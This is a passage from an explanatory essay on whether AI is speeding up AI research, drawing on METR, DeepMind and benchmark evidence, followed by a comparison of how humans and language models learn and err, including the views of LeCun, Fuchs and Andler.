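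METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

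METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed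 by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump caused by moving to larger models would not necessarily happen again.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other weaknesses that METR points out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not reading their own hopes or fears into the data.

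Anthropic's employees report much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. Better measurements have become hard to make. In a trial in early 2025, experienced programmers were about 20% slower with AI tools. METR tried again with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable because so many programmers declined to work without AI.

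Cotra nevertheless thinks that a figure of about ten is plausible, and gets there without using the polls:

- Effective compute grows through better methods and through more computing. If each had supplied half of past growth, and growth from computing stayed the same, growth from methods would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
- If labour and experiments matter about equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, because the effect of labour alone is only its square root. With the lower figure of two, it takes four times the labour.
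- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher speed, keeping it up would take perhaps ten times the labour.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, used the amount of code written to estimate the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the newer code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

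If Cotra is right, roughly ten times the labour has produced twice the progress. That would mean AI already contributes a great deal, but another tenfold increase in labour would have a much smaller effect on progress. Cotra still thinks the acceleration could compound, and warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by contributing on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR also found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would hold up progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because it changed its mind several times as it received more information.

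Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but acknowledged that withholding them makes METR's work harder to verify.

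The assessment also had consequences for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI making progress twice as fast as its best earlier sustained rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

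### Google DeepMind's figures

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration. In its report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, the company rated the risk of AI speeding up AI research as low for now, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The report drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people handed over only 11.9% of the changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

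DeepMind tracks its progress with an index built from 92 tests. From April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more computing power.

These results conflict less with METR's than the headlines suggest. DeepMind's data are too noisy to rule out a 30% acceleration, which would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Anthropic may also be using AI more effectively than DeepMind, or METR's picture may be more recent because of Anthropic's unreleased models.

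At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the faster pace of Gemini releases and their better performance (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He also said that people would continue to oversee the process (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). DeepMind had released more models since October, so its position may have changed. But a general remark from the head of a company competing for customers is weaker evidence than the October measurements, even though those were inconclusive.

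### Can AI choose good experiments?

If chips limit research, it matters a great deal whether AI can learn more from each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this separately from coding ability. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, allowed 40 hours on a single high-end chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each task with the same coding agent, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt.

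The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It typically needed about 17 hours on the chip to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before.

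Final scores, by contrast, have doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The difference may be partly because the last improvements in a score take a lot of computing, so a model that does slightly better can save much of it. This saving counts as extra K in the growth equation, but it doesn't mean that models' results are improving at the same accelerating rate.

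Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of 540 solutions that the models submitted had a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either. The tasks may not have required invention, in which case the result is little evidence of whether AI is capable of it.

Other findings do point to weaknesses. The best experts measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Real research also rarely comes with a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. With so few tasks, though, that could be luck.

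When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on one chip carries over at the same rate to research on huge clusters.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to work on, but AI seems worse at choosing the problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work that human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The models fell well short, mostly because they found the right general directions but did not turn them into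 the approaches that people pursued. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

Both tests treat human choices as the standard, so a model with better ideas than ours could score badly. Still, the results are some evidence that people will have to choose research problems for a while.

### The case for an explosion and the case against

Dwarkesh Patel bases the case for an intelligence explosion on AI's progress in mathematics and says AI could match the best human AI researchers within months, Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes his reasoning. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best in a few years wherever a computer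 can check their answers and they can practise thousands of times. Patel argues that AI research can be checked in the same way, and that much of it consists of trying many things and combining ideas from different fields, which models do well in mathematics.

Patel adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and never has to stop. A machine working at that speed for all 168 hours of the week would do about 42 times as much as a person working 40 hours, close to Patel's figure of 50.

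The analogy holds in that AI researchers get a score when they test a new training method, and models could probably learn from that score. It is weaker in that a computer can often check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method at full scale may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Thousands of rounds of practice would therefore be very expensive. Small experiments need less computing power, but their results do not always hold for large models. If experiments and labour matter equally, 50 times the labour alone would speed up discovery only about sevenfold. This would still be an extraordinary change, but how long it lasted would depend on b.

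The technologist and author Ramez Naam argued in September that no intelligence explosion was imminent. Noahpinion summarizes his argument in four points: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability would bring a smaller speed-up than the last, further progress would need exponentially more computing and money, and there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment has since weakened the last point considerably. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was no acceleration, because the clearest evidence of it comes from models that Anthropic had not released. The point about short tasks is true of current systems, but it will matter less if the tasks keep getting longer. Naam's strongest argument combines diminishing returns with rising costs, since both could persist however good the models become.

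The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support that part with data on spending. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the one before, even as progress accelerated. Using an economic model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Their finding doesn't rule one out, because past researchers could not copy themselves, so companies had to pay for every increase in effort. If better AI supplied the effort, research effort might grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

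Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, has long stressed the limits on such a substitution. Erdil argued in 2025 that better methods came largely from having more computing for experiments, so automated researchers would soon run short of it. Besides reasoning, research requires keeping a long project coherent and coping with unfamiliar practical problems. Machines that could do all of that could also automate much of the economy, so Erdil expected AI research to be automated alongside other work, not years ahead of it. The results of 2026 have shown that AI can help researchers substantially before it reaches that point, though not that it can remove the need for more chips.

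Noahpinion argues that AI will exceed people in most domains fairly soon without an intelligence explosion, if it keeps improving at the steady pace of recent years. Even growth that gradually slows can pass the human level. An explosion would matter more for how much warning people get than for whether AI becomes superintelligent.

### How to tell who is right

Everyone in this debate can accept that AI has made research faster, but they disagree about what happens next. METR's comparison of two periods cannot settle the disagreement, because a single increase in speed is consistent with both views. If Patel is right, progress should go from double the old rate to triple or quadruple it. On the view of Naam, Garicano and Imas, it should instead settle at a higher speed or slow down again unless companies spend much more on computing.

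The most useful thing to measure would therefore be how long each successive doubling in the efficiency of AI methods takes, after allowing for growth in computing and staff. One or two doublings would not be enough, because the second takes 0.87 or 1.15 times as long as the first in the worked cases above, and measurements as uncertain as METR's could easily miss that difference. But after five doublings, the next would take half as long as the first in one case and twice as long in the other.

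The count should start once AI does most of the research. While AI is still taking over from people, effort rises faster than capability, so progress can speed up for a time even if b is larger than a.

A company could get earlier evidence by giving one research team better and better models while keeping its supply of chips fixed. If the team's rate of discovery hardly changed, chips would be the main constraint. Anthropic probably has some of the relevant data already, but it redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report.

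## How do people and current machines differ in learning and in error?

A language model stops learning when its training ends. This limits what machines can do more clearly than any other known difference between them and people. Models also need vastly more text than children do, but that matters mainly where text is scarce. Their failures at unfamiliar puzzles looked like a basic weakness in March 2026, but their top score on the best-known test of such puzzles rose from under 1% to over 60% by September.

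### How much text each needs

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear two to seven million words a year. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard 20 to 70 million. Researchers often use the round figure of 100 million, an upper limit that even children in very talkative homes do not reach by 13.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so the model trained on about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the child's 100 million. At seven million words a year, a child would need about 3.5 million years to hear that many. The gap has been widening: Warstadt and colleagues estimated a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 for typical models of a few years ago.

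The ratio exaggerates how badly machines learn language, because the model learns much more than a child does. Its training text covers many languages, several programming languages and a good part of the world's science. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and then check what it has learned.

Since 2023, researchers in an annual contest called BabyLM have trained language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

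In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review results in which the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the majority answer of a group of adults is right 96% of the time. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do.

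The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. Models trained on under 100 million words hardly beat chance on questions like this. They tend to learn rules about word order, while children learn rules about sentence structure.

The models also have advantages over a child in this contest. The rules now allow them about ten passes over the text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of the text used to train the best model was speech addressed to children.

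One explanation for children's efficiency is Noam Chomsky's theory that they are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Some researchers have argued that language models refute this, since they learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models need far more text than a child encounters to do so. They add that this does not prove Chomsky right, because a better learning method without built-in constraints might succeed with less.

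Another explanation is that children, unlike text-only models, see what people are talking about and get replies from adults. BabyLM's organisers tried to test this by letting entrants add pictures or have their model converse with a larger one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model trained with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines, and none trained through conversation beat the best text-only entries. Few teams tried either approach, so this is weak evidence that pictures and conversation do not help. It may show only that nobody yet knows how to make a network use them as a child does.

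Progress on the 10-million-word version has slowed. An early model scored 73%, the 2023 winner 80% and the 2024 winner 81%, and the 2025 winners did not beat that. Commercial developers have had little reason to close the gap, because they can buy more text and more chips.

Models need more data than people do, but they generally reach a similar ability in subjects that people have written about at length. The need for data limits their performance where examples are few, as with a language that has only a few thousand speakers or a kind of industrial accident that has happened twice. Even there, a trained model can often pick up a new task from three or four examples in its instructions, much as an adult draws on years of earlier experience to learn a new card game. But the model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends.

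### Learning after training

Training adjusts a model's weights, which stay fixed once the developer releases the model. The model can still use what a person tells it during a conversation, because it takes in the conversation so far whenever it produces a new token. But this doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same ones.

Developers keep the weights fixed for practical reasons. Millions of people use the same weights, so a change made for one customer would affect all the others, and might reveal that customer's secrets to them. Training a network on a narrow set of new material also tends to damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". Safety tests also apply only to the version that the developer tested.

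The usual substitute for learning in use is to give the model more to read. DeepSeek's model can take in a million tokens at once, about 750,000 words, or roughly what a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. Long texts used to take a great deal of computation, because a standard model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's engineers compress the earlier tokens into summaries, and in some layers the model uses only the most relevant summaries. At a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor did, and 10% of the memory for earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4* presents this as a foundation for exploring "online learning", in which a model would keep learning while in use, so its developers evidently do not equate long contexts with online learning.

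Developers also let agents write notes and read them later. Experiments on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games based on Chollet's ideas, show how much retaining earlier material can help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, in which the software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the software kept the earlier reasoning and, when space ran out, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With both changes, the model scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

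OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, not a fivefold one, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games. The effect was large either way. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first in the official test, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the new settings. Because the weights were the same in both runs, much of the model's apparent inability to learn was a memory problem.

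Notes work best for facts and rules that people can put into words. They are a poorer substitute for skill, which people build through practice and often cannot explain. An experienced employee does not look up how the office works before each decision, and may sense that a figure is wrong before knowing why. This familiarity helps explain why people who know a software project well finish tasks much faster than capable newcomers.

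Nick Bostrom told Business Insider that using today's AI is like working with a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week reports. A well-designed agent now does somewhat better, because it can start each day by reading a detailed handover file. But it still has to read the file every time, and can learn from it only what somebody wrote down.

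Developers can copy a trained model exactly, which partly makes up for this because they have to train each new skill only once. A skill that thousands of customers need will probably reach the model within a release or two, but knowledge that matters to only one company may never reach it.

Fixed weights matter little when a model is proving a theorem, because everything it needs is in the problem statement and the published literature. They do limit work that depends on months of experience with particular people, machines or customers. Longer contexts and better notes have quickly reduced this limit for tasks lasting hours or days, but they do not change the weights.

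### Bodies and bandwidth

People can communicate with each other only very slowly, a severe limitation that machines largely don't share. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, measures it with an "embodiment factor", which is an entity's computing power divided by the rate at which it can communicate.

| | Desktop computer, 2017 | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing (operations per second) | 10 billion | 10^18 |
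| Communication (bits per second) | 1 billion | 100 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

The human computing figure, which comes from an estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to simulate a brain, is very uncertain. But even if it were a million times too high, the human factor would still be 10^10. Computers have also changed since 2017. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second and exchanges 10^12 bits a second has a factor of 1,000, higher than the old desktop's but ten trillion times lower than Lawrence's figure for a person.

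Machines can share what they have learned much faster than people can. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion weights. At four bits each, one machine could send them all to another in less than two hours over a connection of a billion bits a second. At the human rate of 100 bits a second, it would take about 2,000 years. Even if we knew how a great surgeon's brain stored surgical skill, speech would be too slow for the surgeon to pass it on that way.

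Lawrence compares human intelligence to a Formula One engine on bicycle tyres. People can share only a tiny part of what they think, so they have to guess the rest, using detailed models of one another. In one of his examples, someone comes home to find their partner sitting in silence and, without speaking either, goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears because she now knows that the other person knows her mother has died.

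Lawrence suggests that the need to communicate so much through such a narrow channel helped shape human intelligence and perhaps consciousness, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. If he is right, machines that never faced this pressure might be worse at guessing what people mean, and GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what users want fits that idea. But language models learn from the writing of people who did face the pressure, and may pick up much of the skill that way. The gap in bandwidth is not closing, because human speech is not getting faster. The gap gives machines an advantage in working with one another, though a machine working with a person still has to wait for them to read.

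The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs makes a different argument about bodies in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Fuchs, 2022): thinking requires conscious experience, and experience requires a living body. On his account, consciousness begins with the body's efforts to keep itself alive, which we feel as hunger, thirst, pain and pleasure, and higher thought depends on this feeling of being alive. He concludes that a program understands nothing because it has no life to maintain and therefore feels nothing.

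Fuchs argues that computers do not solve problems, because a problem is an obstacle to something one wants, and computers want nothing. He says they do not even calculate, since calculating means aiming at a correct result, and nothing is right or wrong for a program. In his view, we calculate with a computer as we tell the time with a clock that knows nothing about time. He also rejects the comparison of the brain to a computer because all thinking changes the connections between brain cells, so the brain has no separate hardware and software. A language model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed while it is in use.

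Fuchs mainly argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. He describes that role as linking input to output, so pain would be the state that leads from a pricked finger to a cry, much as a fire detector's state leads from smoke to an alarm. He objects that this account leaves out how pain feels.

Functionalists usually also include a state's relations to other mental states. Pain causes worry, distracts us from reading and teaches us to avoid needles, so the fire detector is a poor comparison. Their best-known reply to arguments like Fuchs's is a thought experiment in which brain cells are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that send the same signals. The person would behave the same throughout and keep reporting the same feelings. Fuchs would have to say that experience disappeared at some point or faded away without the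 person ever being able to mention it. Functionalists find that much harder to believe than that the artificial brain is conscious.

Fuchs could answer that no artificial part could do everything a living cell does, since brain cells respond to hormones and many other chemicals as well as to signals from their neighbours. The functionalist can then require the part to respond to those chemicals too. They would still disagree about whether the part lacked anything essential, and neither side has an experiment that would settle it.

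Even if functionalism is true, it does not follow that today's language models think. The replacement argument concerns a machine organised like a brain, and language models are organised very differently. A functionalist could consistently believe that a future machine might have a mind and that GPT-6.2 Astra has none.

Fuchs's central argument is about consciousness and sets no limit on how well machines can perform. He says Sophia, a talking robot, would not become intelligent even if it could give the perfect answer in every conceivable situation. He also says machines completely fail at practical, emotional and creative intelligence, but that is a claim about what they can do, and his central argument doesn't establish it.

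### Uneven errors

Most people who can do advanced mathematics can learn a simple video game. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, but it scored low on two-dimensional puzzle games, which confused its developers.

An early explanation for such unevenness was the way developers train models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even if likelihood should make no difference. When they asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the message was a probable sentence, but only 13% if it was improbable. A person who applied the rule letter by letter would do about equally well on both.

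GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and its successors work through such problems in long chains of reasoning. Training has also changed, so a model's strengths now depend on how easily a computer can check the work as well as on how often similar text appears on the internet. The software around a model can also hide an ability it already has, as the settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest.

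ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of these explanations because its games come without instructions, so players have to work out even the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people had solved all 135 of its environments without having seen them before. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1%.

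The foundation then studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the most common fault was to identify what each action did without working out how the game fitted together. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move how to turn a container, and by its sixth how to pour paint. But it never inferred that copying the picture in the corner required lining up the container before pouring.

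The models also misidentified new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves on that guess. As in the cipher result, the model responded to something familiar from its training instead of the problem it was given.

Scores rose very quickly after that.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Set-up |
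| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| By late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's settings |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard, with notes the model chooses to keep |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Special set-up |

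The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December one from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The scoring method makes the rise look more sudden than it was. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that solves every level in ten times as many moves as the person scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would also score below 100%.

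Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and has not explained the model's improvement on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzle games called Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect these results if some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice at similar games, though a single private test cannot show what Anthropic trained on.

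ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark of static puzzles, is also nearly solved. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden test, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, according to Faisal. It won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Entrants knew the format and could build their systems around it, so the result is better evidence that people can now build software that solves such puzzles than that the software is generally intelligent.

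Opus 5 solved some ARC-AGI-3 puzzles by translating them into algebra and writing equations for reflections, which few people would do when playing a game. It solved five environments that no model had solved before, four of them in about as few moves as people. But people still cannot easily predict where a model will fail, because how hard a task is for us is a poor guide to how hard it is for the model.

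### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun thinks language models make these errors because they lack a "world model", something that predicts the physical results of an action and so lets one try out plans in imagination. A person, for example, can foresee that a glass pushed off a table will fall. LeCun argues that text contains too little of this knowledge because writers leave out what everybody already knows from experience.

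In talks he has supported this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, come to the same amount, so a small child has seen about as much data as the largest models have read, and the child's data was about the physical world. This helps explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, but not how children learn language from so few words, because blind children learn to talk too.

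LeCun also argues that a system that produces one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unrecoverably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is (1 − e)^n. If e is one in 1,000, that chance is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, and recent models often do. An agent may produce 100,000 tokens on a long programming task. If every mistake were fatal, it would need an e of about one in 144,000 to succeed half the time. Models succeed that often largely because they can fix most of their mistakes after running the program and seeing it fail.

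LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an alternative system that would learn largely from video and predict an abstract description of what happens next instead of every detail. It could predict that a car will turn left without predicting how each leaf on the trees behind it will move. It would choose its actions by comparing their predicted results.

Some experiments suggest that networks trained on sequences of symbols can form a world model without this design. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on nothing but lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network usually produced moves that were legal in the new one. The network had evidently learned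 something like a model of the board.

Other networks form much worse models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions nearly all the time, but the map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that could not exist. When they forced it to take detours, its directions failed much more often. A network can therefore perform well on ordinary cases despite having a poor model of the world, as LeCun would expect.

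In the spring, the models playing ARC-AGI-3 games failed to combine turning and pouring into a plan, which is close to the fault LeCun describes. By September, GPT-6 Astra, which is still a language model, was playing such games fairly efficiently, which requires predicting the effects of its moves. The strong claim that language models cannot form usable world models is now hard to defend.

LeCun's narrower claim, about the physical world, has held up better. The games take place on flat grids with a few exact rules, while real objects slip, bend and break in ways that people learn by handling them. Robots would test the claim more directly. If LeCun is right, a robot run by a language model should need far more practice than a person to load an unfamiliar dishwasher, even if the same model does very well at puzzles on a screen.

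## Are current machines surrogates of human intelligence?

Current AI systems are surrogates of human intelligence in that they do some of the same work by other means. In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, the French philosopher Daniel Andler (2023) goes further, arguing that machines can only ever be surrogates because people deal with situations while machines solve problems. He makes a good case that today's systems differ from us in kind. His argument is much less useful for predicting when superintelligent machines might arrive, and Andler himself thinks extremely powerful AI could be only years or decades away.

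### Two aims from the start

AI researchers have had two aims since the 1950s, as Andler and the robotics researcher Mehdi Khamassi explain in their chapter *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025).

One aim of early AI researchers was to build a synthetic intelligence of the same kind as ours. This aim rested on the theory that the mind is a system for processing information. A pocket calculator is a physical device, but it adds if we interpret its keys and display as numbers. Early researchers thought the brain produced intelligence in a broadly similar way, so a computer that processed information as the brain does would be intelligent in the same way we are. On this view, studying the mind and building AI were part of the same project, and Herbert Simon became famous for both.

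The other aim was to build a surrogate, or "ersatz", that behaves suitably and gets the work done by any method. Its designers can borrow ideas from the brain but don't have to.

The terms "synthetic" and "ersatz" come from chemistry. A synthetic substance has the same composition as the natural one, and so the same properties, while an ersatz has a different composition and shares only some useful properties. For example, a diamond grown in a laboratory is a real diamond, while cubic zirconia is an ersatz that looks much like diamond but scratches more easily. An ersatz can also outdo the original in some respects, as cubic zirconia does by splitting light into colours more strongly than diamond. Andler and Khamassi grant that machines have outdone humans in this way at chess and Go.

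The founders of the field saw little conflict between the aims because they believed that thinking was only problem solving. On this view, a machine that solved every kind of problem would be fully intelligent, and each new kind it solved would bring it closer. Andler (2023) described this belief in a talk at the World Policy Conference and devoted most of his argument to trying to show that it is false.

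### The retreats

According to Andler and Khamassi, researchers soon saw how hard the task was and made three retreats. As a temporary measure, they first set aside everything that seems to involve inner experience, including consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's own actions. But human thought is hard to conceive of without any of these, so researchers had in effect also stopped trying to build a human kind of intelligence, which was the second retreat.

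The third retreat changed researchers' daily work the most. Simon and Allen Newell had called one of their early programs the General Problem Solver because they hoped to build a machine that could tackle many kinds of problems, as people do. But most researchers came to write a separate program for each task.

Andler's book, *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, divides this history into five renunciations. Researchers gave up "thinking" thought, equivalence with human intelligence, general intelligence, independence from human intelligence, and reflection. Giving up independence fits a difficulty Andler described in his talk. Machines could not work things out from scratch and needed more information than programmers could enter by hand, so researchers turned to neural networks that learn from examples.

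The retreats were productive because they let researchers work on problems they could solve. Andler and Khamassi give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won some of its makers a Nobel Prize. At the end of the 1990s a few researchers revived the goal of a general machine, under the name AGI, but most of their colleagues regarded it as utopian or as marketing until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Language models have largely reversed the third retreat, since one model can write a poem, plan a course and repair a program, but they have not reversed the other two. Developers still train and select models mainly for what they do, so the present boom is a success for the surrogate aim, extended to many more tasks.

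This history is only moderate evidence about what the machines are, because researchers who aim at one thing can produce another. For example, a network trained on Othello moves formed a model of the board, though nobody designed it to. To show that machines differ from people in kind, Andler needs an argument about what each does.

### Problems and situations

For Andler, a problem is a precise question with a definite solution, even if nobody has found it yet. A situation is something a living being finds itself in and has to deal with. The English summary of the book in Andler's *Academic CV* (2025) describes a situation as presenting itself to someone here and now as a call to act. In a review of the book, *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Boisseau (2024) adds that a situation is always particular and lived, and depends on the relation between an individual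 and its surroundings.

One of Andler's examples is deciding whether to invite an old aunt to a family party. Suppose the aunt quarrelled with the host's father ten years ago and is now in poor health. The host could ask whether there is a free chair, or whether the aunt can get home by train, and both questions have answers. But she first has to decide whether the invitation is mainly about seating, the quarrel, or the chance that the aunt will not live to see another party. Once she has decided, she may have a problem that a machine can help with.

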